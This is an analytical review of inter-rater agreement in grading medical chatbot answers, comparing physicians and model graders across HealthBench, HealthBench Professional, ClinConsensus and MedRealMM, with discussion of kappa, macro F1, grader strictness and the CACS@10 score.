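Raters can disagree even when the qualities they grade are named. In *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, a panel of experts from several professions graded a medication chatbot on five named qualities, including safety and clinical accuracy, using a scale of only three points. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.111. About half the answers had the top grade for both safety and accuracy, so low variation among the answers may also have contributed to the low kappa.

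A reference answer, which shows the grader what a good reply looks like, should also raise agreement, but it can't explain the 0.852 because Zhao and colleagues gave reference answers only to model graders, not to the three specialists. With a reference, the correlation with physicians' scores rose from 0.18 to 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1-14B and from 0.41 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B. It didn't rise for Qwen3-32B, which had already reached 0.61 without one. The references seem to have supplied knowledge that the weaker graders lacked. Physicians who lead centres for these disorders would need a reference less than a general practitioner would.

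Precise categories may also improve agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and a model grader sorted answers to questions about surgery into the same four defined categories and agreed on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.852). The kappa matches the specialists' ICC only by coincidence, since it compares a model with a physician reference standard on a different kind of scale.

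### What sways clinicians' choices

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent collection of clinicians' reasons for their choices between AI answers. On the MedArena website, verified clinicians type a question of their own, see answers from two randomly chosen models side by side, and pick the better one or choose "tie" or "neither". By November 2025, the site had collected 1,571 choices from 357 clinicians, covering 12 models. Clinicians typed a reason for 153 of these choices.

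A language model sorted the reasons into groups. About a third concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references and current guidelines. The paper's abstract places clarity ahead of accuracy, but the results section ranks accuracy second. Detail made up 75% of the reasons when the task was clinical paperwork, while presentation made up 60% when it was a message or explanation for a patient. There were only 153 reasons in total, so these shares are based on small numbers. They do fit how physicians work, since an insurance appeal needs every relevant fact and a message to a frightened patient has to be easy to follow.

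Clinicians also tended to pick longer answers. The median preferred answer had 4,386 characters, 15% more than the median rejected answer's 3,804. When Wu and colleagues accounted for formatting and which model wrote each answer, length no longer had a clear effect. Clinicians were still more likely to prefer answers with bold text and less likely to prefer answers with lists. Adjusting for style moved the top model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to third place but barely changed the overall ranking.

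Formatting may matter because clinicians spent little time on the answers. Two answers of median length total about 8,200 characters, or roughly 1,350 words, which take more than five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The median clinician spent 55 seconds on a pair of answers, and only about one in ten spent more than five and a half minutes. Most of them must have skimmed, and bold text makes it easier to see where to look when skimming.

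Length mattered little in other studies where clinicians scored answers one at a time. When Zhao and colleagues' specialists rated accuracy alone, their scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with length. For the Rwandan clinicians, each standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of a higher rating by 20%. The increase was the same when GPT-5 graded the answers, but the odds more than tripled when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A developer who replaces physicians with a model grader may therefore reward longer answers much more than physicians would.

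Studies that set AI answers against human ones point in different directions:

- In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, which *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* summarises, evaluators chose the chatbot's answer over the physician's 78.6% of the time.
- Physicians from several world regions also ranked answers from GPT-4 above those of verified physicians in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, whatever their level of experience.
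- In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease, evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete but preferred them only 48.4% of the time, which is no different from a coin flip.
- The Rwandan clinicians leaned the other way. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when another clinician had written the answer.

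Williams and colleagues treat the last result as a bias, but it could also partly reflect the human authors' knowledge of local clinics, which the models lacked. A preference rate depends on who wrote the human answers and how much effort they put in, so the difference between 78.6% in one study and 48.4% in another does not show that chatbots got worse.

### What an overall judgement can catch

The best argument for overall judgement is that it can catch what a rubric's writer did not foresee, as several of the reasons clinicians gave in MedArena show. One clinician noticed that a model had cited a reference that does not exist. Another, who had uploaded an image of brain tissue, rejected both answers because one invented a feature of the cells and the other mistook the tissue for liver. A third preferred an answer because it covered what to do if the patient also has psoriasis. A physician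 writing a rubric for the brain image would surely have included the right diagnosis, but would probably not have thought to add a penalty for mistaking the organ.

Physicians making an overall judgement can also consider how the parts of an answer work together. A missing warning matters less in an answer that sends the patient to hospital than in one that advises waiting a week. A rubric with fixed points deducts the same amount in both cases unless its author foresaw the difference. Bedi and colleagues also criticise the rubrics in HealthBench, the best-known benchmark with physician-written rubrics, for rewarding exhaustive and risk-averse answers. A physician giving an overall judgement can mark such an answer down, as one MedArena user did in calling an answer "a bit unwieldy".

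This argument depends on who is judging. The Rwandan clinicians saw possible demographic bias in some of the answers, but the model graders gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding it, even though they had the same definition of bias as the clinicians. The model graders also penalized irrelevant material less than the clinicians did. An overall rating from a model grader may therefore not reflect the local knowledge and dislike of padding that make a physician's rating valuable.

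Even a physician's rating is hard to use without a reason. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong, and a choice alone can't show when this has happened. More than 1,400 of the 1,571 choices had no explanation, so nobody can tell whether the clinician in those cases spotted an invented reference or just found the other answer easier to skim.

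## HealthBench: how far physicians and a model agree on rubric criteria

A physician who grades with a rubric records which requirements she thinks an answer met, so anyone can compare her judgments with a colleague's on each requirement. In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, which includes conversations, rubrics and tens of thousands of these judgments from individual physicians.

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric, and involved 262 physicians, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), a news report of 13 May. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that the physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Language models generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians had drawn up, and the team filtered them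 for relevance, realism and consistency. Physicians then wrote the criteria, which number 48,562 according to *ClinConsensus*, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The work took 11 months, according to Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) in *Health-SCORE*, a paper on turning HealthBench's rubrics into reusable criteria for training models.

Nearly every criterion applies to only one conversation. The exceptions are 34 consensus criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending a user to emergency care and apply to 3,671 of the conversations. OpenAI also sorted the conversations into seven themes, including emergency referrals, seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty.

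HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to check whether an answer meets each criterion. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, calls grading against physicians' criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations". How good the method is depends partly on whether physicians agree when they check the same answer against the same criterion.

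### How often two physicians split

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer checked against one consensus criterion. Most cases (94.1%) had verdicts from exactly two physicians, and the rest had verdicts from three to five. Physicians said "met" 77.0% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

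The paper gives no overall kappa for the physicians, but its totals allow a rough calculation. If two physicians each said "met" 77% of the time without reading anything, they would split on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. They actually split on 22.5%, so

kappa ≈ 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 ≈ 0.36

This treats every case as if it had two graders. Cases with more graders are more likely to produce a split, and the paper's estimate of disagreement between pairs of physicians is slightly lower, at 22.0%, which gives a kappa of 0.38.

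Either figure is close to the 0.326 that nine physicians reached when giving overall ratings to Swiss discharge notes, and far below the 0.852 of the three rare-disease specialists. These comparisons are loose because the answers, physicians and statistics all differ, but they show that itemised criteria don't guarantee close agreement. Physicians also disagree about this much in ordinary practice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, but only 48% on borderline cell changes. In another study, psychiatrists used structured diagnostic criteria and still had a kappa of 0.28 for major depression.

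Agreement is modest partly because a yes/no criterion can still require a broad judgement. For one criterion in Yang and colleagues' list, drawn from HealthBench's rubrics, the grader first decides whether everything in the answer is factually correct, then whether the answer is complete enough to be both helpful and safe. The criterion is met only if both are true. Two physicians who disagree about what "complete enough" means will disagree on this criterion just as they would on a five-point scale.

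Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the criteria by type. The majority vote classed 70.3% as "normative", meaning that they call for a value judgement rather than a check of a fact or procedure. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on normative criteria, but the three models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative. Neither the length of the criterion nor the length of the answer made a clear difference to how often physicians disagreed.

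### Where the variation comes from

A verdict of "met" or "not met" can depend on who gives it, on which criterion it concerns, or on something else. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in verdicts comes from each:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some physicians say "met" more readily than others | 2.4% |
| Answers meet some criteria more often than others | 15.8% |
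| Everything else (the residual) | 81.8% |

The first row measures leniency. Its 2.4% share of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so a fairly lenient physician would say "met" about 82% of the time, against an average of 76% in the paper's model. The 2.4% isn't directly comparable with the 29% and 45% that differences in strictness explained in some medical examinations, because those studies concerned whole scores. A single yes/no verdict contains a lot of random variation that averages out over a long rubric, but leniency does not average out if one physician grades everything.

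Differences in leniency explain very little of the physicians' disagreement. Seven physicians graded unusually, but leaving out their votes changed the share of cases with split votes by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, though they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. Physicians split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, but no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably.

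Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as noise in the physicians' judgement, from differing opinions about particular cases and from inconsistency. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the answer being graded. For example, if one chatbot answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians might both mark the first "met" and the second "not met". They agree completely, but the difference between the two answers still adds to the residual.

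The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation comes from disagreement within a case. The variance due to this disagreement is half the split rate for pairs, or 0.110, and the total variance is 0.181. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation, including the 2.4% from leniency. Roughly 23 percentage points of the residual reflect differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

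The same confusion affects Borgohain and Mariathas's comparison with MedHELM. They set their 2.4%, which measures how much physicians differ in leniency, beside the ICC of 0.43, which measures agreement between MedHELM's clinicians, and suggest that the yes/no format may explain why their figure is much lower. But the share for leniency would be 0% even if physicians answered every case at random, as long as they were all equally likely to say yes.

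A fairer comparison uses the share of variation in HealthBench verdicts that physicians agree on. This share is about 0.39, but 0.158 of it comes from the criteria, and physicians could agree to that extent without reading the answers if they knew which criteria answers usually meet. Among verdicts on the same criterion, the share is about 0.28. MedHELM's 0.43 corresponds to about 0.27 for a single clinician, so the two are about the same. The MedHELM figure is based on only 56 texts, so the match may be luck, but the data give no reason to think that either format produced more agreement.

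### How much the criterion matters

Borgohain and Mariathas next asked why physicians disagree. The rubric criterion accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the measure. They conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much.

Criteria differ more than the small percentage suggests. On the simplest measure, the criterion accounts for 3.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. This share is small because nearly every case has two graders, who either agree or don't, and yes-or-no outcomes vary a great deal even when the underlying risk is the same everywhere. It still corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria, so physicians might disagree on 14% of cases under a fairly clear criterion and 31% under a fairly unclear one. Someone writing a rubric would want to know which criteria are unclear.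 Disagreement also differs between the benchmark's broad groups of cases, from 19.2% for answers under uncertainty to 30.0% for seeking context.

Several physicians had also approved each of the 34 criteria before the study, so it can't show how much harm a badly written criterion does.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns the reasons why a question is hard to answer. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some conversations according to whether information was missing or unclear, or whether medicine itself had no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the graders split:

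| Type of question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

An odds ratio divides the odds of a split in one group by the odds in another. The odds are 28.0 to 72.0, or 0.39, with missing information and 13.2 to 86.8, or 0.15, with no uncertainty, which gives a ratio of about 2.55.

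An invented example may explain the pattern. A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure tablets" but does not name them. The chatbot gives a general warning and suggests asking a pharmacist. One physician accepts this answer, while another thinks the chatbot should have asked which tablets. If the user had instead asked about a treatment on which the evidence is divided, both physicians would probably know this and look for an answer that admits it, so grading would be easier.

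The finding probably covers only answers under uncertainty. The 8,526 cases in the table have an average split rate of 19.2%, the same as the paper's figure for that group, which would be 29% of the data. The regression also has no stated adjustment for the criterion, so if physicians applied different criteria to questions with missing information, the wording of those criteria could account for some of the difference.

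Borgohain and Mariathas recommend filling the information gaps in the conversations. This would probably raise agreement, but it would also remove part of what the benchmark tests, because real users leave out information and a good chatbot has to notice. A more promising remedy is to have the criterion state which missing fact the answer must ask for. Models still have a lot of room to improve at asking for missing information. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on HealthBench's successor and grouped the criteria by what they check. Among the ten top-ranked models overall, the median pass rate was lowest for criteria about gathering and clarifying information, at 66.1%.

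Most disagreement remains unexplained. Physicians split more on middling answers than on clearly good or bad ones, but part of this is automatic. The paper measures an answer's quality from the same verdicts, so a split case can't have a pass rate near 0% or 100%. Attempts to predict splits from the text did poorly. Predictions from simple features such as length ranked a split case above an agreed one 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. A more elaborate method based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

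Some disagreements between physicians may come only from a physician's mood or attention. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell whether physicians consistently hold different opinions or are individually inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsies again repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

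### GPT-4.1 as a grader

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 against the physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas give its macro F1 as 0.709, while agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the seven themes. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician in five themes, was in the top half of physicians in six, and was never in the bottom third. Both papers repeat OpenAI's results without rerunning the check. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the model's agreement with doctors as about the same as agreement between doctors.

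The physicians' overall rate of disagreement supports this summary. If two physicians each say "met" in 77% of cases and disagree in 22.5%, their macro F1 is about 0.68, slightly below GPT-4.1's 0.709. But in some themes, physicians agree so little that a grader can match them and still not be much use. A macro F1 of 0.57 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.14.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the physicians' disagreement limits the figure of 0.709, and that the figure is weak evidence of any fault in GPT-4.1. They are partly right. By the square-root rule from test theory, verdicts with a reliability of 0.36 can't correlate above 0.60 with any grader. If GPT-4.1 says "met" about as often as the physicians do, its 0.709 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.42. A grader that can only answer yes or no would probably fall somewhat short of 0.60 even if it made no mistakes. That still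 leaves room for GPT-4.1's own mistakes, and one overall figure can't show where they are. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they split.

A grader can also match physicians on average and still favour certain answers. OpenAI reported that answers from GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 scored higher than physicians' own answers on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. This result calls for caution because Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models favoured their own answers. Agreement figures would reveal such a bias only if someone broke them down by who wrote the answer.

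Yang and colleagues tested whether scores depend on the choice of grader. They had GPT-4.1 and o3 grade the same set of GPT-5 answers to HealthBench questions about health data, written both with and without extra guidance in the prompt. On each of five qualities, from accuracy to communication, the two graders' average scores differed by no more than 1.2 points out of 100. The choice between these two graders therefore made little difference to the averages, but graders can reach the same average while disagreeing about individual criteria. Both models also come from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes.

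### What 34 criteria can't show

All the agreement figures so far concern the 34 consensus criteria. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, count 8,053 uses of generic criteria in HealthBench's rubrics and 49,184 criteria specific to one question. Their total exceeds 48,562, presumably because they count a reused criterion once for every conversation. The agreement figures therefore leave out 86% of the criteria that determine a HealthBench score, and do not show whether physicians or GPT-4.1 grade those criteria reliably.

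Agreement on those specific criteria could well be higher. A grader needs less judgement to apply "recommends a cold bath" than "is complete enough to be safe". When Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers with two other model graders, the differences between graders were most visible on the generic criteria, which suggests that specific criteria leave a grader less to decide.

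Agreement could also be lower on the conversation-specific criteria, because they did not need approval from several physicians. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) reports that flawed criteria are common in three clinical benchmarks. One flaw is bundling several demands into one criterion. If an answer meets two of three demands, one physician may say "met" and another "not met" even though they agree about the medicine. It is uncertain how common the flaws are, because the rates depended heavily on which model was used to find them. Dixit and Hosseini also report what five models agreed on.

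Newer benchmarks have started to test case-specific criteria directly. *LiveMedBench* uses HealthBench's macro F1 but has two physicians and the model grader judge the criteria written for 50 randomly chosen cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a more careful design. Three senior physicians who had no part in writing the rubrics judge one model's answers to 159 items, three for each of 53 conditions, without seeing each other's verdicts. The team then compares each physician with the other two, using a fourth physician's decision where those two disagree, so each is measured against a cleaner standard than one colleague's opinion.

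However, the benchmark's rule for accepting the model grader is lenient. The grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average. A smaller sample makes it easier to pass because it widens the interval.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released a successor to HealthBench for clinical work in April 2026. OpenMFM's review for clinicians, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), says it has 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 candidates, and that 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed. The tasks use real conversations between physicians and ChatGPT. In about a third of them, the physician was trying to make the model fail.

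Three or more physicians work on each task, in three phases. The physician who had the conversation writes the rubric and gives an overall rating from 1 to 7. A second physician reviews the task for realism, difficulty and rubric quality. In the last phase, physicians resolve remaining ambiguities and confirm that the content is accurate and relevant.

Adjudication should remove many vague or mistaken criteria before anyone uses them, but it doesn't measure how far physicians agree, and OpenMFM gives no figures for agreement. The process ends with one agreed rubric whether the physicians agreed from the start or had to settle many disagreements. Two physicians who agree on a rubric might also apply it differently. Testing this would require physicians who had no part in writing the rubrics to grade the same answers separately.

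Each verdict also matters more here than in the original benchmark. Farrow and colleagues count an average of 2.16 criteria per question, against 11.45 in HealthBench. One wrong verdict changes an answer's score by 50 percentage points if the rubric has two positive criteria with equal points, and by about nine if it has 11. OpenAI averages eight samples per task in its main comparisons, which reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

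The grader is now GPT-5.4, a more capable model than GPT-4.1, so the 0.709 no longer applies. The grader still shares a model with a product it grades, since ChatGPT for Clinicians, which outscored physicians on this benchmark, also ran on GPT-5.4.

Nie and colleagues relied on this set-up in November 2026, when they used HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, to help rank 22 models. They left out the original HealthBench because it no longer separated models well enough. Their rule excludes a benchmark if the scores of eight test models have a standard deviation of 4 points or less out of 100. When scores are that close, a grader that consistently favours one style of answer by a few points can determine which model comes first.

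## ClinConsensus: two physician groups and two model graders on the same criteria

HealthBench's published agreement figures cover only its consensus criteria. *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark from a team at Alibaba, measured agreement on whole rubrics. It has 2,500 open-ended cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes/no criteria. Two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers against the same criteria.

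The cases span 36 specialties, and about three-quarters concern treatment. At least two licensed physicians worked on each one. Some of the 30 criteria are specific to the case, and the others are general. The team compiled 73 consensus criteria that mostly need no knowledge of a particular disease, and the physicians consulted this list when they wrote a rubric.

One published case concerns a 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure. He has had chest tightness on exertion and then chest pain with sweating at night. To meet the criteria, an answer must treat this as an emergency, urge him to seek care and point out missing information, such as his current vital signs. It must also give follow-up advice and cite traceable sources, such as Chinese guidelines.

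Each criterion counts for one point, with no weights for severity and no penalties. An answer therefore gets the same credit for telling the man to get emergency care as for citing a guideline. The chatbot in the fever example lost eight points for the cold bath, but in ClinConsensus harmful advice lowers the score only if it makes the answer fail one of the 30 criteria.

### Two groups of physicians

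The agreement study used answers from 11 models to 250 cases, and each group made 11 × 250 × 30 = 82,500 decisions. The first group had 90 physicians (80 residents and 10 attending physicians), and the second had 45 (39 attending physicians and six of higher rank).

The team calculated macro F1 between the two physician groups separately for each model's answers. It ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, with a mean of 0.772. If the two groups marked criteria as "met" at about the same rate, the mean corresponds to a kappa of 0.54 and the range to kappas of 0.41 to 0.67. This agreement is clearly better than on HealthBench's consensus criteria, where kappa is about 0.36.

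Agreement may be higher because specific criteria leave less to judgement, but differences in the physicians, cases and language could also explain it. A chief physician also carried out 1,857 quality-control actions, which may have raised agreement by removing some careless verdicts before anyone compared the groups.

The figures also compare two groups, not individual physicians. Residents made up 59% of all raters, but they were nearly all of the first group and none of the second, so disagreements may reflect experience as well as ordinary differences of opinion. A resident can easily check whether an answer recommends an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), but may be less able to judge whether a treatment plan fits a patient with three diseases. Comparing residents with each other, and attending physicians with each other, would show how much seniority matters.

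### Why some answers split the groups

The two groups agreed less on some models' answers than on others', even though the cases and criteria were the same. In one of two cases with very low agreement that the team examined, a patient with diabetes reports dizziness, palpitations, chest tightness on exertion and near-fainting, with a blood pressure of 160/98. The groups had a macro F1 of 0.253 on Claude Opus 4.6's answer to this patient, compared with 0.921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's.

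A macro F1 of 0.253 on 30 criteria means that the groups agreed on only eight. Claude's answer was medically plausible and named the main warning signs. But many of the disputed criteria required it to say explicitly when to go to hospital and what to do at home, and to warn against adjusting medication without a doctor. The answer implied some of this or put it in general terms. Most likely, the groups disagreed so often because one accepted the general advice as enough and the other did not.

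In the second, similar case, a 38-year-old woman has inflamed blood vessels in the brain, confirmed by biopsy. Kimi K2.5's answer summarized the disease and its treatment coherently, but macro F1 was 0.302 on this answer, compared with 0.884 on DeepSeek V3.2's. The groups disagreed on whether Kimi's answer made clear when she needs imaging of her blood vessels and what to do if she suddenly gets worse.

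In both cases, the physicians could agree about the medicine and still disagree about how explicit an answer has to be. A rubric can settle this in advance by stating, for example, that the answer must name at least two symptoms that require emergency care. Without such a rule, agreement depends partly on a model's writing style, and graders will agree more often about a model that spells everything out.

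### Strict and lenient graders

Model graders face the same choice about implied advice, and a grader can lean one way without its agreement figures showing it. Suppose physicians mark 40 of 100 criteria as "met", and two invented graders judge the same criteria:

| Grader | Says "met" when physicians say "met" | Says "met" when physicians say "not met" | Agreement | Macro F1 | Share marked "met" |
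|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 28 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 85% | 0.84 | 31% |
| Lenient | 37 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 85% | 0.85 | 49% |

The two model graders match the physicians about equally well, but their scores for the same answers differ by 18 percentage points. The physicians' score, 40%, is between the two.

*MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows how to detect this. Its developers ran five candidate graders on 6,853 of HealthBench's physician-labelled verdicts. They compared how often each grader marked a criterion "met" with the physicians' rate of 77%, then measured agreement separately for the criteria physicians had marked "met" and "not met". Lenient graders agreed almost perfectly with physicians on the "met" criteria but very poorly on the "not met" ones, and overly strict graders showed the opposite pattern.

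The Alibaba team compared two graders for *ClinConsensus*. One is GPT-5.1, prompted to grade strictly. An answer must clearly show the required behaviour and meet every part of a criterion. The other is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the team trained on 52,209 examples of physicians' verdicts. The team tested it on the 82,500 decisions about 11 models whose answers were not in its training data. This test shows that the grader can handle a new chatbot, but not necessarily new cases or new criteria.

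An earlier version of the paper compared model graders with physicians on 285 cases, with answers from 15 models. Mean macro F1 against physicians was 0.815 for GPT-4.1, 0.775 for GPT-5.1 and 0.765 for a previous small grader trained largely on HealthBench data, so GPT-5.1 matched physicians less well than GPT-4.1 despite being newer and more capable. The current version finds that GPT-5.1 leans towards "not met". For all 11 models, it marked fewer criteria as "met" than the physician-trained grader did, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, or about 2.6 of the 30 criteria.

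*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese benchmark, shows a similar gap. It uses 5,620 real consultations from JD Health's online hospital in which patients had uploaded images. A panel of physicians and three model graders used the same rubrics to score Claude Opus 4.7's answers to 200 of these cases. The physicians' average score was 59.5%, while the model graders' averages were between 49.3% and 52.7%.

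The three model graders also agreed more with each other than with the physicians. Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that is more stable when one label is much more common, was 0.87 to 0.89 between pairs of model graders and 0.81 to 0.83 between each grader and the physician panel. GPT-5's agreement with the physicians was much lower on criteria for desirable content (0.77) than on penalties (0.92), and the other graders showed the same pattern. The physicians were more willing than the models to give credit for good content. Averaging the models' grades would not correct this, because all three differ from the physicians in the same direction.

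### Whether the grader changes the ranking

In *ClinConsensus*, the two model graders mostly agreed on the ranking of models. Kendall's tau between the rankings by GPT-5.1 and by the physician-trained grader was 0.636, which means that they ordered 45 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. If the stricter grader had taken the same number of points from every model, the two rankings would have been identical.

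GPT-5.2 came first under both graders, and Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model, stayed in the top three. Under the physician-trained grader, Qwen3.5 Plus moved into the top three and Gemini 3.1 Pro into the top five. Qwen3.5 Plus and the physician-trained grader both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and models often favour their own answers, so the grader may have scored Qwen3.5 Plus too high. But GPT-5.1 may instead have scored it too low. Only the physicians' own ranking of the models could show which grader was right.

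Either grader is adequate for telling the top model from the bottom one, but whether a model ranks second or fourth depends partly on how strict the grader is.

### CACS@10, a score with a threshold

The benchmark's main score is called CACS@10. An answer earns nothing for its first nine criteria. The tenth and every later one earn 1/21 each, because there are 21 steps from 10 to 30. If s is the number of criteria an answer meets,

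CACS@10 = max(0, s − 9) / 21

and a model's score is the average over all its answers, given as a percentage.

| Criteria met | Accuracy | CACS@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 of 30 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 6/21, or 29% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% |

ClinConsensus justifies the threshold by arguing that an answer with a few correct remarks may still be no use to a patient. In its example, a generic reply meets six criteria but doesn't assess how urgent the patient's risk is, while an expert's reply meets 12. The generic reply scores 20% under plain accuracy and zero under CACS@10. The expert's reply scores only 3/21, or 14%, under CACS@10.

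The earlier version of the paper called the measure the Clinically Applicable Consistency Score. The current name, Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score, fits better because the formula can reward inconsistency. Suppose one model meets 12 criteria in every case, while another meets 18 in half the cases and six in the rest. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but the first scores 14% and the second 21%, even though half of the second model's answers fall below the threshold.

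The choice of grader affects the ranking of the 11 models much more than the choice of formula. CACS@10 ranks them exactly as plain accuracy does, and moving the threshold anywhere from six to 16 criteria hardly changes the order (rank correlations of at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). Changing the grader lowers the rank correlation to 0.79.

The threshold makes the absolute scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 leads with a CACS@10 of about 33, and Grok 4.1 Fast is last with about 18. GPT-5.2's score corresponds to meeting about half of the criteria, rather than a third, unless its scores varied enormously from case to case.

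### Physicians' answers met a third of the criteria

The team chose ten as the threshold because physicians who answered cases from the benchmark met an average of 33.96% of the criteria, or about ten of 30, as judged by other physicians. Such a low score is awkward for a benchmark that treats physicians' criteria as the standard for a good answer. It also means the leading model probably met more criteria than the physicians did.

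The grader is unlikely to be the reason for the low score, since physicians grade more generously than GPT-5.1. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.1 graded answers written by attending physicians from leading hospitals. The answers met only seven criteria on average, so the team set the threshold at seven. The threshold has since risen to ten. That increase is close to the 2.6-criterion gap between GPT-5.1 and the physician-trained grader, so most of it may come from the change of grader, although the answers may also have changed. The benchmark now uses physicians' verdicts to set the threshold but GPT-5.1 to score the models, so it holds the models to a stricter standard than the physicians.

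The 34% may mean that the rubrics require more than a good answer normally contains. Several details support this reading. In the chest-pain case, one criterion requires the answer to distinguish facts and guideline recommendations from "model inference", which makes little sense for a human author. The last of the 73 consensus criteria is whether there is a system for users to give feedback on ethical risks. No single answer could provide such a system, since it is a feature of a service, though this criterion may appear in few rubrics. Also, 70% of the cases involve at least two specialties, while a physician usually answers from the viewpoint of one.

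The way the team selected cases could also have favoured excessive rubrics. Physicians graded answers from three leading models and discarded any case on which the score reached 50%. This removed easy cases, as intended, but answers to a simple question with an unreasonably long list of criteria would also score below 50%, so the case would stay in. Senior clinicians checked whether the criteria were necessary, but only in a random sample of about 20% of the remaining cases.

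Alternatively, physicians may know the missing points but write briefly. The team favours this explanation in the earlier version, saying that physicians put the most critical and actionable points first instead of listing everything. About 60% of the cases are worded as coming from clinicians, trainees or other professionals, and a doctor answering a colleague can leave out what the colleague already knows.

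Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing this. For 200 cases, they compared replies physicians sent during routine online work with replies from physicians who had plenty of time and free access to reference materials. The routine replies scored 50.3% and the unhurried ones 60.1%. Some of the difference could reflect who wrote the second set, but haste and brevity plausibly lowered physicians' scores by around ten points. Even if physicians gained that much on ClinConsensus, they would still meet fewer than half the criteria.

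The two benchmarks' scores aren't directly comparable, because MedRealMM's rubrics are much closer to what physicians normally write. They have 3 to 19 criteria and account for the platform's limit on message length. Physicians revised each rubric, but a language model also drafted it after seeing the physician's original reply, which probably gave the routine replies an advantage.

Longer answers hardly scored better on ClinConsensus, with a correlation of 0.06 between length and CACS@10, or 0.21 after accounting for the model and the case. But chatbots rarely write as briefly as a busy doctor, so these correlations don't show how the score would change if a three-sentence reply were expanded to a full page.

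The third reading is that physicians leave out things that matter. A cardiologist who answers the diabetic patient with chest tightness may give sound advice about the heart but forget to ask about the patient's diabetes medication. That omission could harm the patient even if most cardiologists would make it. In that case, the low score reflects a real shortcoming in physicians' answers, and it is useful for a chatbot to mention the medication.

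All three readings may be partly true, but they are hard to tell apart without the criteria's weights. Suppose ten of the 30 criteria are essential and 20 are optional. A physician whose answer meets nine essential criteria and one optional criterion scores 33%, the same as one whose answer meets three essential and seven optional criteria. The first answer is short but good, while the second misses most of what the patient needed.

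ClinConsensus's rubrics also lack penalties, which MedRealMM's include. On MedRealMM's full set of cases, physicians' routine replies scored higher than all 19 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the physicians did, but they also triggered more of the penalties. If physicians are also better at avoiding penalized errors on ClinConsensus's cases, its scores don't measure that.

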